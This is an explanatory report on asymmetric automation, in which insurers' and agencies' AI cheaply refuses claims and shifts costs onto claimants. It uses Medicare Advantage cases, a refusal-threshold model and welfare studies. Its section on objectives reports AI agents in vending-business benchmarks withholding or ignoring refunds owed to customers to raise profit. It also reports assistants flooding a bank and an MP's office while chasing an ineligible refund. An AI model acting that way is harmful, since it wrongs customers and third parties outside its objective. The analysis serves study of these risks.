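# Asymmetric automation: how one organisation's AI imposes costs on weaker counterparties

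## Background: when one side automates and the other does not

Asymmetric automation occurs when an organisation uses AI to make or prepare its decisions about people who still respond by hand. A health insurer can then refuse to pay for a treatment, or a benefits agency can demand money back, at almost no cost per case. The recipient has to read the refusal or demand, find out the reason for it, collect documents, write back and wait. If the decision was wrong and the recipient gives up, the decision stands and the recipient bears the consequences.

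Much of the evidence comes from US health insurance, where insurers often decide before or during treatment whether to pay for it. One nursing-home stay from 2020 left a fairly full record of who spent what.

### A dispute over one stay

Dolores Millam broke her leg in a fall that summer. After surgery she moved into a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3, with a doctor's order to stay off the leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare insured her under Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, reconstructed what happened next from court papers, other records and the account of Millam's daughter, Holly Hennessy.

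An algorithm that the insurer used predicted a stay of 15 days, ending around August 18. Tools of this kind, such as nH Predict from the contractor naviHealth, compare a new patient with earlier ones in a database, so one more prediction costs next to nothing once the database exists. A couple of days after the predicted date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, Millam and her daughter received notice that payment had ended. Millam still could not put weight on the leg, and staff moved her with a mechanical lift. So far the insurer had spent the price of a prediction, of a letter and of whatever review lay between them. (NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, told Ross and Herman that its tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only guides planning for a patient's care.)

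From then on, most of the burden fell on the family. By Hennessy's estimate, it took about 100 phone calls to learn why payment had stopped and which places might take her mother. She kept her mother in the home while the bill grew daily, and she appealed. Medicare's appeal process has five stages. The insurer first reviewed its own decision and upheld it. An outside reviewer, which Medicare calls a quality improvement organization, then upheld it too. The next stage was a hearing before a judge, which takes months and a lot of paperwork. Hennessy reached it with help from a Wisconsin agency for older people that she had heard about during those calls.

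Millam went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000. The hearing took place by video a few days later, and the official record contains no argument from UnitedHealthcare. On November 25 the judge found that the insurer had given no good reason to stop paying and should cover her treatment in full. The insurer therefore owed roughly what it would have owed without the dispute, but three months later. Such an order settles the bill but does nothing about the hundred phone calls or the months a family spent not knowing whether it owed $40,000.

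Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, also won, but it took more than a year. Her insurer had stopped paying on the 17th day, after a prediction of 16.6 days, and in the meantime she spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. A refusal that is hard on a patient can still be correct under the rules. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes how Judith Sullivan appealed twice and then went before a judge, who sided with UnitedHealthcare even though it sent nobody to the hearing.

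### Prior authorization and appeals

Millam's dispute began in the middle of a stay, but insurers can also review care earlier or later. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, names each kind of check. *Prior authorization* is an insurer's requirement that it approve a treatment before it will pay. *Concurrent review* takes place while the patient is receiving care, as with Millam. *Claims review* takes place afterwards and determines whether and how much the insurer pays. The industry calls a review of whether care is medically necessary *utilization review* or *utilization management*.

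For a nursing-home admission, prior authorization usually starts in a hospital. A doctor or hospital staff member sends the insurer a request with medical records attached. The insurer, or a contractor such as naviHealth, compares the request with its coverage criteria and approves or refuses it. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require prior authorization for nursing-facility stays, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Insurers require it because these stays are expensive. Traditional Medicare paid $16,000 for an average stay in 2023. According to KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise*, the government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly amount per enrollee, however much care that person needs. The insurer therefore keeps the money it would have spent on a stay it does not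 cover.

The inspector general of the federal health department examined the outcomes of such requests at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of them, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

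Those who did appeal waited six days on average for a decision, and ten days or more in 17% of cases, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a nursing-home trade group's reading of the same data. The patient meanwhile waits in a hospital bed, and KFF points out that many Medicare Advantage plans charge the patient for each hospital day. Once a nursing home admits the patient, its staff have to write further requests asking the insurer to keep paying. LeadingAge puts the number of these requests at two to four per stay.

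### Who the AI works for

In this report, the *deploying organisation* is the one that runs the AI and whose objective the AI serves. In Millam's case that was UnitedHealthcare, together with any contractor running software for it. A *counterparty* is a person or organisation that deals with the deploying organisation and must respond to what its AI does. Millam and the nursing home waiting to be paid were both counterparties. A *principal* is someone on whose behalf an AI acts and whose instructions it follows. A *third party* is anyone who is affected by the AI's actions and is not its principal.

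Millam was a member of the plan, so a lawyer would not call her a third party. Membership gave her rights against the insurer, which is why a judge could rule in her favour. But a contract with a company does not make anyone a principal of the company's software, and Millam could not tell the algorithm to allow for the six weeks that her doctor had ordered. She may not have known that it existed. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Wisconsin patients without charge, told Ross and Herman that her clients never get the algorithm's report and that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself.

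The insurer's legal duties only partly narrow this gap. US law requires those who run an employer's health plan to act in the best interest of the people enrolled in it, but KFF reports that enrollees who sued employers for breaching that duty have not succeeded so far. Such a duty also binds the company, so it affects the software only if someone at the company builds it into the software's objective or checks the output against it.

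An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. Factory smoke is the textbook example, and a patient's extra days in hospital during an appeal are another. *Cost shifting* is narrower: it means lowering one's own costs by raising someone else's. For example, an insurer shifts costs if it used to have a nurse phone the family before it stopped paying, and now sends a form letter instead. The insurer saves an hour of the nurse's time, and the family spends an afternoon finding out what the nurse would have told them. If a clerk sends the letter to the wrong address, the family still bears a cost but the insurer saves nothing, so the mistake creates an externality but doesn't shift costs.

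Competition could in principle shift some of this burden back to insurers. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth and later sold it, told Ross and Herman that insurers who deny care inappropriately are "only hurting themselves reputationally". Hennessy did refuse to buy a Medicare Advantage plan when she turned 65. But some of her friends still called their UnitedHealthcare plan wonderful, and she answered that it is, "until you need the big stuff". Most customers learn how a plan handles a long recovery only when they need one.

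### Three ways to be unequal

The most visible inequality is in how much effort each side needs to take another step. The insurer generates a prediction and sends a notice, while Hennessy had to make a long round of telephone calls and later join a court hearing from the side of the road during a drive to Florida.

The two sides can also differ in how capable their AI is. NaviHealth's database held 6 million patients. Families and doctors now have their own tools, and KFF describes services that draft an appeal letter from a patient's records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. These tools make it easier for a family to appeal, but they may not be as good at arguing as the insurer's system is at predicting.

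The two sides also differ in their *ability to bear an error*. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in a deal valued at $2.5 billion, and $40,000 wrongly paid or withheld is negligible for a company of that size. An insurer also makes so many of these decisions that its mistakes in one direction partly offset its mistakes in the other. A patient with a single stay has no other decisions to offset a mistake. Even a perfect, free appeal tool would not have helped Walter with the bills that fell due before her appeal was over.

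This burden on patients can arise without bad intent or a biased tool. Insurers had reasons to look harder at nursing-home stays. Ross and Herman write that for decades nursing homes and similar facilities made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that was unnecessary or that they never gave. Even a tool whose predictions are too long exactly as often as they are too short can create extra work for patients. When a prediction is too long, the patient recovers, leaves early, and nobody has reason to complain. When it is too short and the insurer stops paying without checking it, the patient has to prove it wrong.

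### How many insurers use AI

The broadest count comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together. Sixteen states sent questions to large health insurers in October 2024, and 93 companies answered. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 78 of them, or 84%, said they used AI for some purpose.

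For particular tasks, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, give 37% for prior authorization, 44% for claims and 56% for utilization management, and describe these as insurers already using AI. The survey's own counts yield those percentages only if one adds the companies that planned to start within a year:

| Task | Already in use | Planned within a year | Sum as a share of 93 insurers |
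|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 37% |
| Claims | 31 | 10 | 44% |
| Utilization management | 42 | 10 | 56% |

On the narrower count, about 19% of the insurers were using AI in prior authorization when they answered, 33% in claims and 45% in utilization management. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports higher figures of 29%, 62% and 70% for the same three tasks. Those figures match the survey's counts if one excludes, for each task, the companies that had no plans to use AI in it.

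The regulators' definition of AI was broad enough to include generalized linear models, which are statistical methods much older than the current wave of AI. The 84% therefore includes some companies that few people would describe as AI users. The questions also covered only individual, employer and student plans, not Medicare Advantage, where Millam's and Walter's disputes arose.

No survey of similar reach seems to have replaced this one. Insurance Business' *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (2026) describes a poll of 70 executives, fewer than half of them from insurers, which is not presented as representative of the market. More official information may come from regulators. State regulators are piloting a tool for examining insurers' AI systems, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use,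 Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that California's insurance department had begun asking insurers how they use AI.

### When automation saves work on both sides

Insurers approve most prior authorization requests, so review usually means a form and a delay before approval. In 2025 they refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 18% in plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, and the median decision took about a day, according to MedCity News' *Insurers Denied 12%-18% of Prior Authorization Requests in 2025* (2026). Software that reads the record and immediately approves requests that meet the criteria saves the doctor's office the wait and the insurer the reviewer's time. Mello and colleagues consider clearly allowable requests well suited to automation for this reason, and add that automating them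 would free medical reviewers for harder cases.

TAHP (2026), a trade group of Texas health plans, told state legislators that one company's tool had cut the time to approve prescription drugs from 8.5 hours to under 30 seconds, and that about 80% of requests go through automatically when the documentation is sufficient. TAHP has an interest in the outcome, but the NAIC survey is consistent with its account. Among 76 insurers selling individual policies, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and only nine to review them for denial.

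That ratio is only partly reassuring, because a system that approves the easy requests also determines which requests go to a person. Mello and colleagues worry that if AI has also assembled the evidence and written the summary, the reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review refusals on clinical grounds. Less than a year later, some of them chose not to sign an update to the pledge, according to Sausser and Rayasam (2026), in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*. A patient whose request is not approved automatically still has to appeal as Hennessy did, and the time the software saved on other requests shortens that appeal only if the insurer chooses to use it on appeals.

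## How an objective that leaves out the other side's costs shifts work and errors

An organisation can sometimes profit from refusing a valid claim, depending on how much a refusal costs the organisation and how much an objection costs the claimant. The model below shows what happens when automation lowers only one of those costs. Its numbers are illustrative, and the model applies to a benefits agency or a retailer as well as a health insurer.

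### Claims that nobody contests

Suppose a claim is valid and worth B dollars. Refusing it costs the organisation r in staff time, software and postage, beyond what processing a payment would cost. Contesting the refusal costs the claimant k in time and money. A contest succeeds with probability w, in which case the organisation pays B.

A claimant who weighs these amounts contests only if the expected payment, wB, exceeds k, which means B must exceed k/w. An organisation that looks only at its own spending gains from an uncontested refusal whenever B exceeds r. It can therefore profitably refuse valid claims worth between r and k/w, and nobody will contest them.

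Let w be 0.8 and k be $60, so k/w is $75. If a clerk reads each file and writes each letter, r might be $50. Software that does both might cut r to $1.

| | r | k | Valid claims refused and never contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides work by hand | $50 | $60 | $50 to $75 |
| Only the organisation automates | $1 | $60 | $1 to $75 |
| Both sides automate | $1 | $1 | $1 to $1.25 |

In the first row, a claimant owed $30 gets paid because refusing the claim would cost more than $30 of a clerk's time. The clerk's wage protected small claimants, though nobody intended it to. In the second row, the claimant loses that protection even though their own position has not changed.

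Some automation, such as direct electronic links between doctors' and insurers' records systems, lowers costs for both sides. AJMC's *CAQH Index Finds $20 Billion in Cost Savings Opportunities* (2026) reports that US healthcare could save more than $20 billion a year by moving its remaining manual paperwork to electronic systems, and that only 40% of prior authorization was fully electronic. The two sides are moving at different speeds. CAQH, the industry body behind the index, found that 63% of medical plans were still building the required links for prior authorization, while only 20% of providers had begun to implement them.

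### Claims that the claimant does contest

Larger claims are worth appealing, and the organisation then also pays h to handle each appeal. Refusing such a claim costs the organisation r + h + wB on average, while paying it at once costs B.

If a valid claim is for $1,000, r is $1 and h is $100, refusing it costs the organisation $901 on average, which is $99 less than paying it. The claimant should have received $1,000 but can expect only $800 from contesting the refusal, and spends $60 on the contest, so loses $260. Of that loss, $200 goes to the organisation, because one valid contest in five fails. The claimant loses $161 more than the organisation gains, and that difference is the claimant's $60 plus the organisation's $101, all spent on work that helps nobody.

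A contested refusal is profitable only if (1 − w)B exceeds r + h, which means the claim must be above $750 with a clerk or $505 with the software. The organisation would lose $30 by having a clerk refuse a $600 claim, so it pays the claim. With the software, it gains $19 by refusing, and the claimant loses $180. Claims between $75 and $505 are safer from refusal because their owners would contest it and the appeals would cost the organisation more than it saved.

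Cheap appeals help claimants much less with large claims than with small ones. If k falls to $1, the organisation still gains $99 from refusing the $1,000 claim, and the claimant still loses $201. If the organisation then also automates its appeals desk and h falls to $1, it can profit from refusing any contested claim above $10. Making the appeals process more accurate helps more. If w were 0.95 and h still $100, contested refusals would be profitable only for claims above $2,020.

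Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment and Nitpicky Behaviors in Insurance*, model a similar choice but find a different pattern for small claims. Their insurer sees the loss first and then decides how hard to scrutinise it. Scrutiny reduces the expected payment by some share, and each further reduction costs more than the last in investigation, negotiation and reputation. The insurer pays small claims in full, because even light scrutiny would cost more than it saved, and reduces its payments on large ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of insurers that use AI to settle small claims within 30 seconds. Policyholders in their model don't decide whether to object, so there is no group of small claimants who stay silent. In both models, though, as scrutiny becomes cheaper, it becomes profitable on smaller claims.

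### Where the system draws the line

So far we have assumed that the organisation knows the claim is valid. Usually it can only estimate the probability, p, that it is. If it pays an invalid claim, it wastes W. If it refuses a valid one, the claimant suffers harm H. This harm can be far greater than the sum in dispute, for example when a patient leaves rehabilitation too early. Let λ (lambda) be the share of H that the organisation counts.

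The expected waste from paying is (1 − p)W, and the harm that the organisation counts from refusing is pλH. Its system refuses when the waste is the larger of the two, which works out as

p < W / (W + λH).

If W is $1,000 and H is $4,000, an organisation that counts all the harm (λ = 1) refuses claims whose probability of being valid is below 0.20. If it counts only a tenth of the harm (λ = 0.1), the threshold rises to about 0.71.

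If an organisation correctly estimates that each of 100 claims has a 0.7 chance of being valid, refusing them all avoids $30,000 of waste and does $280,000 of harm to 70 people with valid claims. At λ = 0.1 the organisation counts only $28,000 of that harm, so it refuses them all. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of its predictions would find no fault. Better predictions would help, because fewer claims would fall between 0.20 and 0.71, but they would not change the threshold.

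An organisation can have a low λ without callous managers. Suppose it counts only its own costs, and one in ten wrongly refused claimants comes back and makes it bear the full harm, while the other nine give up. Its λ is then 0.1. The formula also generously assumes that paying a valid claim is no loss to the organisation. An organisation that books every payment as a $1,000 expense refuses whenever pλH is below $1,000. At λ = 0.1, it refuses even claims it knows to be valid, and it pays those only if λ is at least 0.25.

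### Pigou's gap and Coase's bargain

Economists have long had an explanation for why nobody inside the organisation corrects this. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou distinguished an investment's return to its owner, the private net product, from its return to society as a whole, the social net product. Self-interested owners invest where the private return is highest, which serves society only where the two returns match. In the $1,000 example, a refusal has a private return of $99 and a social return of minus $161. The remedy associated with Pigou is a charge equal to the cost that falls on others. A charge of $260 for each such refusal would turn the organisation's $99 gain into a $161 loss, so the organisation would pay the claim.

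Software that learns by trial and error can also neglect costs to others when its objective leaves them out. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent chooses between a fast action that pollutes and a slower detour. When rewarded only for its own results, the agent overwhelmingly took the fast action, and pollution built up. A simple subsidy for the detour changed what it learned, and total welfare rose significantly.

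Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that harm of this kind is reciprocal. Restricting a rancher's cattle to protect a farmer's crops harms the rancher. A rule that makes insurers pay quickly likewise protects people with valid claims but costs other members money when invalid claims are paid. Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would agree on whatever arrangement produced the most total value, regardless of which side the law favoured.

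Such a bargain is possible in the $1,000 dispute. The claimant expects a net $740 from contesting and the organisation expects to spend $901, so both would prefer an immediate settlement at any sum in between. Settling would save the full $161 that a contest would cost the two sides together, but the claimant would still receive at least $99 less than the organisation owed. A person with a $70 claim has no bargaining power, because a contest would bring in $56 on average and cost $60. An organisation that knows this has no reason to offer anything. Bargaining is costly in practice, as Coase stressed, and here the claimant bears most of the cost.

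### Objectives that leave something out

AI researchers encountered the same problem when designing reward functions, the formulas that determine what a system tries to maximise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. If an objective covers only one aspect of the world, the system has no reason to avoid disrupting the rest, and may cause a large disruption for a tiny advantage on its task. The $600 claim has the same structure, with $19 on one side and $180 on the other.

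As one remedy, Amodei and colleagues consider penalising a system for changing its surroundings, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In claims handling, this could easily push the system towards refusal, because doing nothing usually means not paying. They also note that doing nothing can be unsafe, as when someone carrying a heavy box just stops. An insurer that ends payment in the middle of a nursing-home stay is in much the same position. They suggest that the real concern is negative externalities and that side effects are only a stand-in, since nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. *Be Considerate* (2021) builds on that idea by including the future welfare of others in the agent's objective, which amounts to giving it a λ above zero.

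Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this omission mathematically. Their principal cares about several features of the world, resources are limited, and the AI's objective includes only some of those features. They derive the conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely drives the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. One of their remedies is to let the principal revise the objective over time, which works because the principal feels the loss and wants to fix it. In a claims system, the claimant bears the loss, while the organisation that could revise the objective sees lower spending.

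Experiments in which AI agents run a shop suggest what a profit-only objective does in practice. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored only on its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists customers' refund demands among the difficulties the designers added. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matched the model above. According to Inc., the agent offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. It reasoned that bad reviews were a real risk, "but so is the time cost" of processing the refund. Ignoring the customer took less effort than paying, so r, apart from the reviews, was below zero.

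Newer models have behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 set a record balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 refused customers refunds and that Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Yet the best performer, GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515, compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Astra never lied, and Andon Labs counts it among the models that score well without misconduct. The customers were simulated and each model had only six runs, but the results suggest that a profit objective allows this conduct but does not require it.

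### Reputation and repeat business

The basic model omits customers who leave. If one in twenty people with a wrongly refused claim leaves, and each would have brought in $1,000 of future profit, then each wrongful refusal costs the organisation an average of $50 more. This restores roughly the protection that the clerk's wage used to give.

How often this happens depends on how easily customers can leave. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, analyse call centres where the first person to answer has little authority to pay, so callers who want more must take extra steps to reach a manager. They had interviewed call-centre managers, and one centre in India forbade its first-level staff to offer any refund. Callers who insisted had to ring the US headquarters during its business hours. In their plain-language account, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019),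 they argue that companies with a large market share can get away with annoying people, and they name airlines, cable and telephone providers as the businesses that frustrate customers most. Zhu told a newspaper, quoted by RetailWire, that companies still fighting for market share often prioritise service, and he expected even Amazon's service to decline if it faced less competition.

Chen and colleagues show that customers' doubts about how an insurer will treat their claims can hurt the insurer too. Policyholders who expect it to trim their claims value the policy less. They choose higher deductibles and lower premiums, and the insurer's profit falls. An insurer that could commit in advance would never trim claims and would sell full coverage. But once a large claim arrives, trimming it saves money, so a promise alone isn't credible. The same pattern appears in their model with perfect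 competition, which suggests that competition alone does not fix the problem. Chen and colleagues propose automation as part of the solution, because a system that pays a pre-agreed sum with no room for discretion would make the promise believable.

### Claimants who misjudge their chances

The model assumes that the claimant knows w, the probability that a contest succeeds. A claimant who believes that contests succeed three times in ten, when they actually succeed eight times in ten, will not contest anything below $200. The organisation can then refuse claims from $1 to $200 without a fight, instead of $1 to $75. It can benefit from this without deceiving anyone, because a refusal letter that omits how appeals usually end is enough. Overconfident claimants have the opposite effect, since they contest more and raise the organisation's costs.

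Patients seldom appeal nursing-home refusals, although nearly all such appeals to the insurer succeed, which suggests that pessimism, or something like it, deters many of them. The average stay costs $16,000, so a patient with even odds of winning who weighed the expected gain against the cost would forgo an appeal only if it cost more than $8,000. Some of the unappealed refusals were surely correct, and some patients found other care, but if every patient made this calculation, we would expect far more appeals on claims of this size.

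The cost k also varies from person to person. *Why is customer service so bad?* cites research suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle with customer service. If so, a company that treats every caller identically will on average pay these groups less for the same complaint.

### Rules and courts

Regulation can change almost any quantity in the model. If a rule requires a doctor to read the file before each refusal, r goes back up, perhaps to the clerk's $50. Penalties and audits raise λ by making the organisation pay for harm it would otherwise ignore.

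Contract law can already make an insurer bear some of the cost of refusing a claim. In *Nitpicky Insurers and the Law of Contracts* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2017), the insurer can either accept a claim as it stands or pay for an investigation that might find evidence to justify a refusal in court. The court then decides which account of the policyholder's behaviour is more probable. Because an unsupported refusal would fail, the insurer has to spend money before it can refuse. Its remaining power to refuse is useful because a homeowner whose insurer had to pay for every theft would have less reason to lock the door.

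A court that decides on the balance of probabilities in effect sets the refusal threshold at 0.5. It would therefore order payment of the many claims that a system with λ = 0.1 refuses despite a chance of between 0.5 and 0.71 that they are valid. But this restrains the organisation only if claimants can afford to go to court, and the person with the $70 claim cannot. Software may also make investigation cheap, and the need for evidence would then deter fewer refusals than it did when an investigator had to visit in person.

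### Claims that really are invalid

Some hassle is useful because it deters dishonest claimants more than honest ones. A shop that makes customers bring in a broken laptop before it refunds them turns away people whose laptops are fine. In the model, if contesting takes $60 of trouble (k) and a contest over an invalid claim succeeds only one time in ten (w), the claim is worth contesting only above $600 (k/w), compared with $75 for a valid claim. If k falls to $1, an invalid claim becomes worth pursuing at anything above $10.

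In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI asked six AI assistants to recover £350 for a cancelled train after the claims deadline had passed. The user told them to try everything possible, and a language model played every recipient. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. All six assistants asked the user's bank to reverse the payment. The bank received 152 messages, many of them about identity checks that the assistants could not complete, and reversed nothing. Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages in twelve weeks, so low cost alone does not make an assistant send many messages. But at a dollar or less per attempt, even a 1% chance of £350 is worth pursuing for the user, while the organisation that receives the messages has to read them all.

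Bourgeon and Picard (2014), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, make a similar case for scrutiny by insurers. An investigation costs the insurer money and recovers nothing if the claim is honest. Letting the insurer trim payments on claims it has investigated makes investigating more worthwhile, and the greater risk of detection discourages fraud. They conclude that some of this trimming, which they call nitpicking, is good for society when fraud is a concern. Chen and colleagues dispute how far this argument goes. In their model, when the insurer can commit to an investigation policy but not to restraint in trimming, fraud disappears but the trimming continues.

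They also cite 136,232 complaints about US property and casualty insurers from 2005 to 2011. Almost three quarters concerned the settlement of claims, and nearly 60% of all the complaints ended in the customer's favour. They infer from this that nitpicking often affects honest people. The inference is reasonable but loose, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain, so the figure can't be used to estimate the share of all trimmed claims that were honest.

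## The work passed to the other side, and who gives up

In the refusal model, the single number k stood for everything a claimant spends on contesting a decision. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the costs of dealing with the state into three kinds. *Learning costs* come from finding out what help exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. *Compliance costs* are the time and money spent on forms, documents, interviews and travel. *Psychological costs* include stress, stigma and the sense of having no say in the outcome.

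Indiana raised all three at once after 2007, when it replaced local welfare caseworkers with call centres and online forms run by IBM. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, collect examples from court records and earlier reporting. Refusal notices never specified the applicant's mistake, and each call reached a different operator, so people had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Because the new system was paperless, they also had to resubmit any document the state held only on paper. One woman with terminal cancer lost her benefits because she missed an interview while in hospital, even though she phoned the call centre to explain.

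Fear of giving a wrong answer is another psychological cost. US benefit applications often run to dozens of pages, and a wrong answer to certain questions can lead to criminal fraud charges, according to *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2020).

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", use *sludge* to mean friction that makes it harder for people to get something they want or would benefit from, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but a long phone call to cancel. Sludge is a term of criticism, but an administrative burden may be justified. Asking for proof of income, for example, burdens every applicant but keeps out some people who don't qualify.

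### The case for hassle

Some economists go further and argue that hassle can be useful even when it produces no information. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) suggested that an ordeal, such as a long queue, deters people who have little need of a benefit. Suppose the benefit is worth $100 and the queue takes four hours. Someone who could earn $40 an hour would lose $160 by waiting and stays away, while someone who could earn $10 an hour would lose only $40 and joins the queue. The agency directs its money to the poorer person without checking anyone's income. The better targeting may be worth more than the hours wasted in the queue.

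The result depends on the type of hassle. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that the same model can give the opposite answer if the task is harder for people with less ability. If a complicated form replaces the queue and takes the first person two hours and the second twelve, the time it takes is worth $80 to the first and $120 to the second, so only the better-paid person applies.

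### Who stops applying

Deshpande and Li tested the argument on disability benefits. From 2000 on, the US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices. Field office staff help people apply but do not make the medical decision, so a closure makes applying harder without changing who qualifies. Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The timing of the closures appeared to be random, although the choice of offices was not.

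Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. In an average postal area, 3.3 fewer people applied each quarter and 2.6 fewer received benefits. A useful ordeal should deter ineligible people more than eligible ones, but these figures imply that nearly four in five of the missing applicants would have qualified, compared with a little over half of applicants in general.

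Applications fell most, by 34%, among people whose claims examiners refuse at first but who win on appeal. They fell by only 3% among the most severely disabled and by 5% among people who never qualify. The closures thus did the most damage to people with valid claims that are hard to recognise, who would also be most at risk from a system that approves only the obvious cases. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates.

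The closures also shifted costs in the sense used earlier. The agency's savings were mostly rent, while the trip to the nearest office became about 10 minutes longer by car and 37 minutes longer by public transport. Deshpande and Li attribute 4% of the fall in applications to longer drives and 54% to congestion at the remaining offices. They estimate that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar of benefit, accepting the government's definition of who deserves help. If only the most severely disabled deserve it, the benefits outweighed the costs.

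A randomised experiment on food benefits gives the ordeal argument more support. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. They took about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who probably qualified for SNAP but did not receive it, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group got no special contact. Another got a letter and a reminder postcard telling them that they probably qualified and giving the state's phone number. The third got almost the same post, but with the number of a non-profit whose staff filled in the application and helped collect the documents.

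After nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only information and 18% of those who also got help. Each additional enrolment cost about $20 with information alone and $60 with help, while SNAP benefits for older people averaged about $1,500 a year.

The people who enrolled because of the letters and the help were less needy than those who enrolled unaided. They were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits, which means they had higher net incomes. As Nichols and Zeckhauser would expect, the hurdles had been keeping out people with less need. But about 70% of those who received a letter never phoned, and they looked needier than the people who did. Some may never have opened the envelope. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people underestimate what they would gain by applying, and that the neediest underestimate it most. People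 who make that mistake will give up on applying even if they need the benefit.

### Indiana's automated welfare system

Indiana is a closer test of what happens when an organisation automates. In December 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications for several benefits. Governor Mitch Daniels had complained of fraud, high error rates and poor service under the old system, and officials hoped to cut costs and make it more convenient to apply. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, though the state still made the final decisions.

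The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Calls soon overwhelmed the centres, and tens of thousands went unanswered. By early 2009 the backlog of lost documents had reached nearly 283,000, and a single missing document was enough for a refusal. Some workers fell so far behind that they recommended early refusals to make their performance look timely. The state stopped the expansion in January 2009, after converting 59 of its 92 counties, and ended the contract that December.

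Because the rollout stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could compare the converted counties with those that kept their caseworkers. They used records on nearly 3 million recipients and left out the two most populous counties, which had little in common with the others. Enrolment trends in the two groups were almost the same before the change. Afterwards, enrolment fell in the converted counties relative to the rest, while enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, did not change significantly.

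| Programme | Usual interval before recipients must prove eligibility again | Relative change after one year | Relative change after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families (TANF) | 6 months | −24% | None |
| Food benefits (SNAP) | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −2% |

The programmes that checked people most often lost the most recipients in the first year. TANF recipients are also poorer on average, so they might have coped less well. To separate the two explanations, Wu and Meyer looked at people who received all three benefits before the change. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% in TANF, by 4.2% in SNAP and hardly at all in Medicaid. The same people, dealing with the same call centres, were more likely to lose a benefit if they had to renew it more often.

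The fall in Medicaid enrolment is no longer statistically significant once Wu and Meyer allow for whole groups of counties switching on the same date. The falls in SNAP and TANF enrolment, averaged over the three years after the change, remain significant, though with less confidence.

The system improved targeting among new applicants but worsened it among existing recipients. People who newly joined SNAP in the converted counties had 8.9% lower past incomes and a 6.7% higher disability rate than those who joined elsewhere, so the system had deterred applicants with less need. But people who dropped out of SNAP in the converted counties also had 7.9% lower past incomes and a 5.1% higher disability rate than those who left elsewhere. Wu and Meyer explain this by supposing that hassle deters both the least needy and the most needy. The least needy are common among first-time applicants and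 rare among people who have depended on a benefit for years.

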